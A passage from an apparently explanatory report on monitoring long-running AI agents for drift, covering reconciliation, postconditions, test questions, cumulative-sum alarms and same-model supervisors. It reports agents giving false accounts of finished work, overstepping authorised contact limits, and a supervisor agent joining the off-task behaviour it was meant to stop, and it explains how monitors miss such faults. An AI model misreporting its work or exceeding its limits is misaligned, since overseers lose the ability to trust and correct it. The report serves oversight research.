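One automated check was enough to cause the fault, and fifteen didn't clearly make it worse. Restoring the description ended the fault at once, even within the same conversation, so it doesn't meet the persistence condition. The fault lasted only because its cause was present on every turn, as with the bugs behind the Claude Code complaints.

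The user in the original incident contradicted the agent, which then seemed to recover. In the experiments, the same reply restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose description had stayed in place. The scoring categories changed after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave almost the same difference.

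Paul moved toward the model's default character, since the agents usually said they were Claude. A monitor that raises an alarm when an agent leaves its default character would probably have missed this fault. If an agent has an assigned persona, the monitor needs to use that persona as its reference. The simplest safeguard, as with standing rules, is to check that the persona text is in the context on every turn.

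### Drift in coding sessions

Lu's coding conversations stayed near the default, which suggests that agents doing ordinary tasks are fairly safe from drift, though these were simulated chats of at most 15 turns, without tools. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, some with thousands of agent steps. They copied the context at various points, added questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" to the copy, and had another model score each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's usual manner). They compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

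On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler. A model might choose Python instead of saying that it had no preferences. All 23 models read the same Claude session, so part of the effect could be imitation of Claude. In tests of models from September 2026 on a sample of sessions, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

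In the wider set of sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction made no real difference. Shuffled history and history from an unrelated session had about the same effect, so the shift doesn't seem to depend on a particular sequence of events. These results don't look like self-reinforcing drift. The size of the shift also depends heavily on the judge. One judge found an average shift of 0.17 points across the 57 sessions, others found a shift in the opposite direction, and the five-judge consensus was about 1% of the scale.

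It's also doubtful that a liking for Python makes an agent worse. The model answered questions about who or what it was nearly the same way as before. There was a practical problem in one test, where four Claude models from 2025 and early 2026 were told to output one command with no introduction and obeyed 17 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. Newer models mostly passed such format tests. The evidence from coding therefore shows a small, early change in manner, much milder than the night Claudius claimed to be human. A shop agent deals with more upset customers than a coding agent, so it may get more of the messages that made Lu's models drift.

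### What an activation check needs

An operator can read activations while the agent works, without asking it anything, but this requires access to the model's internals. Operators who use Claude or GPT through an API don't have that access, so only the provider could run the check. For closed models, *Nautilus Compass* (2026) proposes matching prompts against reference patterns, which users can write themselves, but this method uses text rather than the model's internal state.

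The check also needs a healthy range, measured on the same model at the same layer. Lu's cap is too high to use as an alarm threshold. The researchers set it near the average position of default responses, so if healthy readings spread evenly around their average, about half of them would fall below it. That does little harm when the response is a small correction to the activations, but healthy runs would trigger an alarm constantly. The owner would need to set a much lower threshold, using readings from many healthy runs. Readings from the agent's own first day may not be a reliable baseline, since the shift in Ding's coding sessions was already present at the first checkpoint.

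The latest message strongly influences the reading, so the range should also depend on what the agent has just read. A low reading may be normal after a grieving customer's email but would be suspicious after a stock lookup. One way to avoid this dependence is to copy the agent's context at regular intervals, give each copy the same neutral message, and compare the readings.

Even a well-calibrated reading may miss a change in behaviour. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along Lu's axis after a coding session, its position recovered but its answers scored slightly worse. They tested only one layer and a few strengths, so another setting might work better. A larger problem is that the axis measures a model's persona, not whether its work is correct. The tea agent was selling tins that didn't exist at five o'clock on the day of the Assam mistake, but it was still polite, organised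 and helpful, as its developer had trained it to be, so its activations would probably have looked healthy.

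## Checking an agent against outside records and with test questions

To discover the tea agent's missing tins, someone had to check a record the agent hadn't written, such as the supplier's list of accepted orders.

### Is any work getting finished?

The most basic automatic check is whether the agent's process is still running. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a personal agent with a supervisor, a program that restarts any part that crashes. Over 23 days, the supervisor handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes without human help. But when the agent reviewed five jobs it had given to a coding sub-agent, it found that four were marked "succeeded" even though the sub-agent had only discussed the code and never run any. The failing component also reported itself as operational in every case collected in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

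A progress signal counts finished work, preferably as recorded in somebody else's system. For a shop, that could be parcels the courier has collected or refunds the bank has paid. The count has to be compared with an expected rate, because work that never happens leaves no record. Wu describes a daily analysis job that was ready to run, but nobody had added it to the scheduler. It never started, so it produced no errors. Wu's remedy was a program that compares the jobs that should exist with those actually in the scheduler.

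Progress signals would catch agents that gradually stopped working, like those in MerchantBench, but they are much less effective at catching an agent that is busy with the wrong thing. The tea agent took orders all afternoon, so a count of orders would have looked excellent. A count of parcels would have revealed the problem, but not before Friday.

The measurement can also fail. At one point Springdrift's log listed work cycles as pending, with no tokens used, although the agent had called its tools and received results. In Wu's system, a backup failed for 60 days. The diagnostic tools lacked permission to access the disk, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. A progress check should therefore treat "zero" and "unable to measure" as different results.

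### Reconciliation

Accountants reconcile their books with bank statements, and the same procedure works for an agent's notes. A program extracts a claim from the notes and looks up the same fact in a source the agent can't edit. It then allows for legitimate differences and raises an alarm if the remaining discrepancy is too large.

Suppose the tea agent's notes from 9 a.m. list 40 tins in stock, but at 5 p.m. the ledger kept by the warehouse staff lists 12. The program shouldn't simply subtract one from the other, because tins may have come and gone during the day. If the staff shipped 6 tins and received none, the unexplained gap is

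40 + 0 − 6 − 12 = 22

With a tolerance of two tins for breakages and half-packed parcels, this difference triggers an alarm. The agent may still be right, since the staff may have forgotten to record a delivery, so somebody should count the tins on the shelf. Until then, the harness can block sales of more than 12 tins.

The source has to be independent of the agent. If the agent had added sixty tins to the ledger when it sent the supplier's form, its notes and the ledger would match, but both would be wrong. The program also has to check the right claim. On the day of the Assam mistake, the agent's stock count of six tins matched the database, but the false claim was about the delivery.

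| Claim in the agent's notes | Outside source |
|---|---|
| 40 tins in stock | Warehouse ledger or a shelf count |
| 60 tins on the way | Supplier's list of accepted orders |
| The café has paid | Bank statement |
| The program works | A new run of a test suite the agent can't change |

The best evidence on reconciliation comes from coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions and compared their claims with the commands and results that preceded them. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the evidence or went beyond it. They also studied 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In two cases, the results were genuine but didn't support the agent's claim. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its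 changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository. Another reported a healthy deployment, but the health result came from an older version of the program.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find any. About 9% of its alarms were false. It flagged only 2.2% of faithful claims, but a report contained nearly six scored claims on average, so if the false alarms are independent, about one fully accurate report in eight would still trigger an alarm. One false alarm concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The installation had succeeded, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't listed the file afterwards.

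This detector compares the report with tool results from the same session, so it can't correct a misleading tool result or find a fact that nobody looked up. For that, the check has to query the live system, sometimes more than once. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved. Each time, it had made a test write that happened to succeed just before the fault came back. The benchmark's checks on the final state caught all 11 false reports. Without the outside process, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

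A claim is also easier to check if the agent commits to it in advance. In Arjmandi's game-playing agent, a hypothesis counts as tested only if the model logged a prediction before acting and ordinary code matched it with what happened, so the model can't revise the prediction afterwards. A wrong theory can still pass if a better one predicts the same result. The agent completed no levels in 52 runs, so the design shows that such bookkeeping is feasible, but not that it improves an agent's work.

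### Fixed conditions

Some mistakes violate a condition that should hold whatever the agent believes. For a shop, one such condition is

tins promised ≤ tins in stock + tins in confirmed deliveries

When the café asked for twenty tins, the right-hand side was 6 + 0. A program that enforced this condition would have blocked the order without reading the agent's notes. The requirement that every standing rule still be in the context is another fixed condition.

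The simplest version in the literature may be the minimum standard in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. This would catch an agent that promises a refund and never issues it, but not one that refunds the wrong amount.

Someone has to think of each condition in advance. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the conditions then in place would not have fully prevented any of them, but that those added afterwards would largely block a repeat of 13. The first result partly reflects how Wu selected the incidents, so the reason for the misses is more informative. In 12 of the 15, the fault was of a kind that no condition had ever covered.

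Fixed conditions can also stop working without anyone noticing. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and always passed. Wu discovered this when a planted fault failed to set off a new check. Planting a fault is the surest way to test an alarm. Conditions that are too general cause the opposite problem, false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test by Katsaros in which generic rules raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

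### Checking single steps

A successful tool call shows only that the tool accepted the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking a postcondition, a statement about how the world should look after the action. For an invoice, the postcondition is

the row exists AND the invoice number is right AND the amount is right

A check that looked only for the row would pass a half-completed entry. For the tea agent's order, the postcondition would be a confirmed order for sixty tins of Assam in the supplier's system. The system had no such order at 8:10, but the same would have been true of a valid order that the supplier hadn't processed yet, so the check should record such a step as pending and try again by a deadline. People have to write these postconditions for each kind of action, because software can't infer them from the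 tool call alone.

A task can fail even when each step succeeds. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents operate robots and added checks on every grasp and placement. The checks agreed with human labels 89% of the time. In three sets of 60 simulated runs, the agents declared success in 14 failed runs without the checks, in 13 when the harness told them which actions had failed, and in 15 when it also retried those actions. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The researchers conclude that somebody must also check the whole task.

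### Why outcomes arrive late

Profit is what the tea shop's owner cares about, and an agent can't easily improve it by writing a cheerful report. But profit is noisy. Suppose daily profit averages £100 with a standard deviation of £60, and a degraded agent loses £20 a day. The average over n days has a standard error of 60/√n, so the loss reaches two standard errors after

n = (2 × 60 / 20)² = 36 days

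Waiting for refunds and bad reviews delays detection further. An agent's intermediate decisions can reveal a problem much sooner. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent was allowed to contact only certain people and received messages pressing it to contact more. In all 15 runs, it made at least one database query that left out an authorised restriction. It went on to contact people outside the permitted group in only two runs, so an owner who checked only completed actions would have missed the problem in the other 13.

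An early sign can also be misleading. In 17 of 20 runs in another part of the study, the agent opened promotional material that it should not send, but it never put any of the content in an email.

### Known answers and questions about the goal

The owner can ask the agent test questions instead of waiting for a decision that reveals whether it has degraded. A test question is a fixed question or small task for which the owner already knows how a healthy agent would respond.

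A test question can reveal a suspected fault only if the fault would change the agent's answer. A tea agent with a false belief about its stock would still do arithmetic correctly, so an arithmetic question would show only that the model was working. Arjmandi used known answers more narrowly, to test whether the model was reading its context. The harness planted dummy rows in each part of the prompt and checked whether the model's output repeated them. This check and two other technical checks disqualified four of the first eight runs, each because of a real defect. Springdrift also includes test prompts that use random tokens to reveal whether injected text has hijacked the model, but Brady describes them without evaluating them.

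The drifted trading agents often gave the right answer to "What is your goal?" while keeping the wrong shares. An agent can also know the facts and still make a bad decision. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 18 systems the same 19,663 situations. They asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked and whether the rules allowed a particular step, and separately asked for the best next action. Among the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

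Based on the study's published figures for GPT-6.1, the only system tested that reasoned before answering, an alarm triggered by any wrong factual answer would detect about 15% of its wrong actions and would also go off for 4.5% of its right ones. These were ordinary mistakes in single decisions, not drift over a long run, but an agent that has drifted can also answer factual questions correctly and still act wrongly.

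Asking an agent to make a decision reveals more if the assigned goal and the suspected one lead to different choices. Suppose the owner suspects that the tea agent cares more about fast replies than profit. The owner could ask, "There is time for one more job today. Fifteen routine emails are waiting, and the courier's offer to save £200 a month ends at six. Which do you do?" The question doesn't mention profit because that would give away the answer.

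Suppose 95% of healthy agents would choose the courier, but only 40% of drifted ones. This question's detection rate can then exceed its false alarm rate by at most 55 points. If 99% of healthy agents and 95% of drifted ones can recite their goal, the limit for a question that asks them to recite it is just 4 points. These numbers are invented, and the owner would have to measure the real ones by testing agents already known to be healthy or drifted.

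### Why the question should go to a copy

Whatever an agent reads or writes becomes part of its record, including test questions and its answers to them. A question about profit would remind the tea agent of its goal, and reminders reduced drift in earlier experiments, so the agent might pass the test and then drift again. Worse, an imaginary café order from a test question could end up in the agent's notes as a real one.

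Ding and colleagues avoided this by questioning copies of their coding sessions and discarding each copy after it answered. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) does the same after every turn of a dialogue to check whether a model still has the same item in mind. Both projects used copies to measure models, so they show that the technique works but not how well it protects a working agent.

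The copy of a shop agent must not have access to the real inbox or order form. The harness can stop the copy at the first action it proposes, or return simulated results if the test needs several steps. A question that tests the agent's decisions should look like the next email it would receive. Ding's questions began by asking the model to set the coding task aside. That suits a question about the model's character, but the model can then tell that its next answer isn't part of the job.

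### Comparison with a fresh copy

Most of a shop's decisions have no answer key. For these, a fresh copy like the one imagined for MerchantBench can supply a reference. It receives only the goal, the rules and facts that somebody has verified. The procedure has four steps:

1. The harness picks a sample of real decisions and saves the situation at each one.
2. A copy of the running agent, with its full context, proposes an action.
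3. A fresh copy proposes an action in the same situation.
4. A program counts how often the two differ.

The program needs a rule for what counts as a difference. *DriftGuard* (2026), which tests how a stored memory changes an agent's next action, compares the choice of tool, the arguments and the structure of the action. By that rule, accepting the café's order and asking the supplier about it are different actions, but two polite refusals with different greetings should count as the same.

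Some disagreement is pure chance. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports that copies of the same model often diverged after continuing from the same point, even with the sampling temperature at zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Half of the copies of a 14-billion-parameter model diverged, as did 90–96% of the copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on different serving software. Those figures cover whole continuations, so single decisions should differ less, but a raw disagreement rate means little without a baseline for how often copies disagree by chance.

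The baseline can come from running each kind of copy twice. Let B be the disagreement between old and fresh copies, W₁ the disagreement between two old copies, and W₂ that between two fresh ones. Then

excess = B − (W₁ + W₂) / 2

If an old copy takes action i with probability pᵢ and a fresh one with probability qᵢ, the expected excess for one decision is ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². This is zero when old and fresh copies take each action with the same probability, however random their choices are, and one when old copies always take one action and fresh copies always take another.

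Suppose the sample contains 50 decisions, with B at 28%, W₁ at 12% and W₂ at 8%. The excess is 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about ±14 points if the rates are independent. Fifty decisions are therefore barely enough to detect even a change this large. Decisions from the same day may also depend on the same false belief, which would make the real margin wider.

Using this comparison as a health check for working agents is still a proposal. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for a research standard with the same basic design, keeping the state of the world fixed and changing only the history. None of the earlier experiments it reviews reports measuring how well repeated runs agree. Research on long runs is scarce in general. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers relevant to validating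 agents and found only 14 mainly about whether behaviour stays valid over time.

### Does a fresh copy see more?

Experiments on reviewing finished work offer partial support. In Bai's main simulations, Claude Code and Codex declared success in 82% and 71% of their failed runs. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false success claims as false and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge used the same underlying model as the agent. These rates cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would doubt a real success. Overclaiming was less common in *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, where agents wrongly claimed success in 15–34% of failed attempts, though some attempts ran out of budget before the agent could claim anything.

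In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were less likely to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new context. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself make it more lenient.

But a new context doesn't necessarily fix poor judgment. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing for Claude Opus 4.6 to find. On a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, a fresh session got 28.6%, a single review in the original session got 27.1%, and a second review there got 21.7%. The fresh session's advantage was statistically reliable only over the second review. Song claimed more in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the additional claims after being unable to confirm the records of one run.

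Self-review can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 when the reviewer came from another model family. A different model may therefore be the better reviewer. However, the fresh copy used to measure drift should be the same model as the agent, because otherwise a disagreement could come from the agent's history, the difference between models, or both.

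Agreement between the two copies doesn't prove that the agent is healthy, because they share the same weaknesses. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) cites studies in which repeated runs agreed on a wrong interpretation. The comparison also depends on the verified facts coming from outside the agent's notes. If the owner copies "60 tins on the way" from those notes into the fresh copy's briefing, both copies will accept the café's order.

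### When the older agent knows more

An agent that has run a shop for a month should sometimes disagree with a newcomer, because it may know that a certain customer always pays late or that a supplier closes on Wednesdays. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same coding task, the real session history improved their tool calls even though it had changed their manner. The researchers attribute the improvement to the task information in the history.

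A disagreement should therefore be investigated. The harness prompts a copy of the older agent to list the facts that support its choice, and someone checks those facts against outside records. The fresh copy then receives the confirmed facts and decides again. If it now agrees with the older agent, the older agent probably had relevant facts that the fresh copy lacked. If it still disagrees, the confirmed facts don't explain the difference, and the older agent's choice may rest on a false belief or an old habit. The fresh copy should get only the facts, because a wrong argument can mislead it too, as the experiments on contextual drag found. This procedure is also a proposal, and no published trial shows how often it would give the right answer.

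The delisted gift boxes are a hard case for this check because the older agent can no longer say why it stopped selling them. In October, a fresh copy would want to bring them back, but it should agree to keep them off the list once it had the price, the costs and the breakages from the refund ledger. By January, the ledger would show far fewer breakages, so the fresh copy would sell the boxes again, and the older agent would have only its note to support keeping them off the list.

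## Monitors that follow an agent's actions over time

Counting an agent's actions takes much less computation than comparing the agent with a fresh copy, which requires several model calls for every decision. The harness already logs each tool call and its result, so a small program can track how often calls fail, how often the agent repeats a call, how many turns pass without action, and how the agent divides its calls among its tools.

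Suppose that in a healthy week the tea agent makes 40% of its calls to the inbox, 30% to the stock database, 20% to the supplier and 10% to the price list. Three weeks later the shares are 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Half the sum of the differences measures how far the pattern has moved:

½ (30 + 10 + 15 + 5) = 30 points

An agent that had started to pursue fast replies instead of profit would produce a change like this, but so would a rush of Christmas letters.

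A monitor that only counts failed calls can miss a degraded agent. Once Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped using its tools in Vending-Bench, it had no failed calls, so a monitor has to count turns without tool calls separately.

### Adding up small changes

An alarm that goes off when more than 40% of calls fail in one hour will miss a failure rate that settles at 30%. The cumulative-sum rule, a standard tool of factory quality control, catches such changes by adding up small excesses:

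S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the measurement for period t, such as the share of calls that failed, and k is an allowance set between the healthy rate and the rate the owner wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S rises above a limit h. S can't fall below zero, so a month of good measurements doesn't hide a bad week that follows it.

Suppose a healthy agent's failure rate is 0.10, k is 0.20 and h is 1. Each healthy period would lower S by 0.10, so it stays at zero. If the failure rate then rises to 0.30, S grows by 0.10 per period and sets off the alarm when it reaches 1, after about ten periods. When the new rate is above k, the delay is about h divided by the difference between them. A rise to 0.22 would take about 50 periods to detect, and a rise to 0.19, which is below k, might never set off the alarm.

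Real rates vary by chance, so h has to suit the length of the period. If each period is a single call, x is 0 or 1, and two failures close together push S above 1. With the same k and h, a healthy agent would then set off a false alarm about every 46 calls.

The rule suits idle steps well. Kimi K2.6, for example, left 68% of its decision windows unused after it gave up on its MerchantBench shop. With x equal to 1 for an unused window, k at 0.5 and h at 4, the alarm would have come after about 23 windows, or less than two weeks, with more than eight months of the year left. If a healthy agent leaves 30% of windows unused, it would cause a false alarm roughly once in twelve years. Both estimates assume that one window doesn't affect the next, which is optimistic, since a shop may have nothing to do for several days in a row.

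The healthy rate may also depend on how long a run has lasted. Statisticians describe this with the hazard, the number of runs that fail at a step divided by the number that reached it. If 5 of 100 runs fail at the first step and 19 of the remaining 95 fail at the second, the hazard rises from 5% to 20%. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung used this method on 84,540 runs of a 20-step game in which an agent could claim a reward immediately or keep waiting. Agents that claimed it early tended to write about impulse, while those that claimed it later wrote more often about fatigue or about costs and benefits. The hazard curve from a short game about patience can't be reused for a shop, but a monitor can apply the same method by comparing an agent's 300th step with the 300th steps of healthy agents.

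### When the baseline follows the agent

Healthy rates change for good reasons, such as a new tool or a busy season, so it is tempting to let the program update its own baseline. A common way is to move the baseline b a fixed fraction α of the way toward each new measurement:

b(t) = b(t−1) + α (x(t) − b(t−1))

Suppose the failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30 over 100 days, by 0.002 a day, and α is 0.1. The baseline trails the rate by at most 0.002/0.1, or 0.02. If the rule allows an excess of 0.10 over the baseline, S stays at zero, and by day 100 the program treats a failure rate of nearly 30% as normal. With the baseline fixed at 0.10, the same rule sets off the alarm on day 82.

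A moving baseline can absorb even a sudden change. If the rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 overnight, the baseline closes a tenth of the remaining gap each day. S peaks at about 0.34 within a week, well short of the limit of 1, and then falls back to zero. It is safer to change the baseline only after somebody has checked the agent's work.

### The Agent Stability Index

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes a broader measure for teams of agents, the Agent Stability Index. It uses twelve measurements, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. It averages them within four groups, then combines the groups using weights.

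| Group | Weight | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.30 | Meaning of answers to equivalent inputs, reasoning steps, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, values passed to each tool |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, specialisation |
| Boundaries | 0.20 | Length of replies, new kinds of error, human interventions |

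The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The program calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Some measurements, including the one for choice of tools, compare sliding windows with each other. Their baseline therefore moves, and they can miss a slow change because each window looks much like the last.

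The weighting also lets large changes in one area go undetected. If an agent's tool use changed completely while everything else stayed perfectly stable, the index would fall to exactly 0.75, which isn't below the limit. A stability index also can't detect an agent that was wrong from the start, because its later behaviour matches its baseline.

In Rath's projections from 847 simulated workflows, drift cuts task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and makes human interventions about three times as frequent. The claim that three remedies together reduce drift by 81.5% comes from the same simulation. Rath took the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters, so the figures show only what follows from his assumptions. The discussion calls the results "our data", which makes it easy to miss that they were not measured on working agents. The index may still be a useful list of things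 to log.

### Predicting a forbidden outcome

Some harmful sequences consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. An agent may read customers' emails, save them to a file and send a summary to a colleague, and the summary turns out to contain the raw data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to predict such leaks before they happened:

1. After each action, a program updates three facts about the run, which are the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone.
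2. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run is violated if the agent has read sensitive data, has used the network and has done something irreversible.
3. The researchers counted how often each level followed each other level in 285 training runs. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.
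4. The program uses the chain to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if that chance is too high.

From the mild level, for instance, a run had a 13% chance of going straight to violated at the next step, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of becoming elevated. An elevated run had a 7% chance of a violation at each step. The chance of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore

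0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Over five steps it was 46%. Oddly, it was only about 30% from the critical level. Mild states were common in communication tasks, where violations were frequent, while critical states occurred in every kind of task. The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task.

The monitor caught 36 of 38 violating runs in the test set (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). It gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. Tracking the previous level as well as the current one didn't change the detection or false alarm rate. The runs came from Claude Sonnet and averaged 8.3 steps, far fewer than a shop agent takes in a day.

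The results look less impressive beside the violation rates for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every run in the first two rows, without looking at any actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). It would perform about as well as the monitor and warn even earlier. The published results therefore don't show that following the agent's actions detects violations much better than knowing only what kind of job it has.

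The labels also favored the monitor, because the rules that classify actions for it are largely the ones that decided which runs counted as violations. The rules depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an agent that carefully removed all personal details before sending an email could still get a violation label. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this. It may partly explain why a language model judge, Claude Haiku, did much worse when it assessed each step, with 53% detection and 38% false alarms. Also showing it the three most recent actions raised detection to 58% and false alarms to 47%.

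This design would need changes before it could monitor a long-running agent, because the first two facts in step 1 can never improve. If customers' addresses count as sensitive, the tea agent would enter the violated state as soon as it had read one and answered an email, and it would stay there for the rest of the month. The paper's finding that every agent eventually violates safety has the same cause. If risk can rise but never fall, and each level has some chance of leading to the next, every run that goes on forever must eventually reach the highest level.

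### Loops and skipped phases in programming

Programming agents are easier to monitor because most repairs follow the same order. The agent finds the relevant code, reproduces the bug, edits the code and tests the result. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that is built around this order and keeps two simple records of each run.

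One record of the agent's run is a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show which action followed which. If the agent opens a file, runs a test and opens the same file again, an arrow leads back to an earlier point. One such arrow may be harmless, but repeated loops mean the agent is stuck. The other record reduces the run to a sequence of phases. A missing phase means the agent skipped something, such as testing before it submitted its work, and more than seven steps in one phase counts as stagnation. The threshold is seven because the longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones.

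When a rule triggers, a stronger model reads the recent steps and suggests what to do next. If the agent is repeating itself or has skipped a phase, the harness also blocks the proposed action, up to five times in a row. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete fix and then got stuck on test scripts that wouldn't run. Without the monitor, the run failed at step 55. With it, the agent was advised at step 22 to leave the scripts and re-examine the main logic, and it submitted a correct fix at step 33.

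Liu and colleagues compared several set-ups on the Python problems of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software faults. In one set-up, the stronger model reviewed the run every five steps, whether or not a rule had been triggered. The table shows the share of problems each set-up solved.

| Agent's model | No help | Fixed messages when a rule is triggered | Reviewer every five steps | Reviewer when a rule is triggered |
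|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 25% | 29% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 19% | 26% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

The scheduled reviewer did worse mainly because it broke more runs that had succeeded without help. It broke 44 of these and fixed 99 that had failed, while the reviewer triggered by a rule broke 11 and fixed 92. In one of the scheduled reviewer's failures, the agent had just opened the code that contained the bug, but the reviewer concluded that the agent hadn't found it and told it to keep exploring. The researchers argue that a model asked for corrective advice is biased toward finding something wrong, so they used fixed rules to determine when to ask.

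Some of the gains are luck, since the same agent can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. On problems where two unaided runs had the same outcome, the rule-triggered reviewer added 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 on the full set. The smaller gain is still good for a reviewer that costs about eight cents per problem.

The rules are better for prompting advice than for distinguishing degraded runs from healthy ones. MiniMax-M2.5 solved more than half of the problems unaided, yet the monitor called the reviewer in 83% of the model's runs. Across all three models, at least one warning sign appeared in 86% of unaided runs on SWE-bench Pro. A short, unneeded suggestion does little harm, but an owner who received alarms for five out of six runs would soon stop reading them. The rules can also miss failures, since an agent can go through every phase in the right order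 and still fix the wrong bug.

### A supervisor on the same model

A reviewer can also be a second agent that works alongside the first permanently. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office shop experiment whose first phase included the blue blazer episode. Claudius, the shopkeeper, now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a chief executive called Seymour Cash, an agent on the same underlying model, partly to stop Claudius from giving too much away. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack.

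Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite having Cash as its chief executive.

The two agents also distracted each other from their work. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had chatted all night and ended up talking about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. The supervisor was taking part in the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Counting the overnight messages that led to no order or sale would have detected the problem. Anthropic eventually stopped the conversations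 with firmer prompts.

Both agents could also miss the same problem. When an engineer offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash called the idea brilliant. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Anthropic says Cash, the chief executive, shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is unsurprising because both agents ran on the same model.

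Shared blind spots limit what a reviewer can add. Let s be the share of the agent's errors that fall into a blind spot common to both, and m the share of the other errors that the reviewer misses. The share that gets past the reviewer is

s + (1 − s) m

If m is 20% and there are no shared blind spots, 20% of errors get through. If half of the errors are in shared blind spots, 60% get through. Adding a second reviewer on the same model lowers this only to 52%, even if its other misses are independent of the first's, and no number of such reviewers can bring it below 50%.

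The evidence from the shop is limited. An approval isn't always a mistake, since some customers probably deserved a refund. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the prompts during the same months, and never ran the shop with a chief executive agent that used a different model. It reports that one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. The procedure raised prices and lengthened delivery estimates, but it based Claudius's promises on facts that neither agent had made up.

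Hong found that models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to distrust a model's opinion of work like its own. A supervisor with the same preferences would tend to approve whatever it would have written itself. The models may favour a familiar style, or they may fail to recognise what makes the human work better. Rewriting both versions in a neutral style might help with the first problem but not the second.

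### When other agents are the reference

The owner of many similar machines can look for faults by checking which machines behave differently from the rest. This works if faults are rare and independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that faults in AI agents may be neither rare nor independent.

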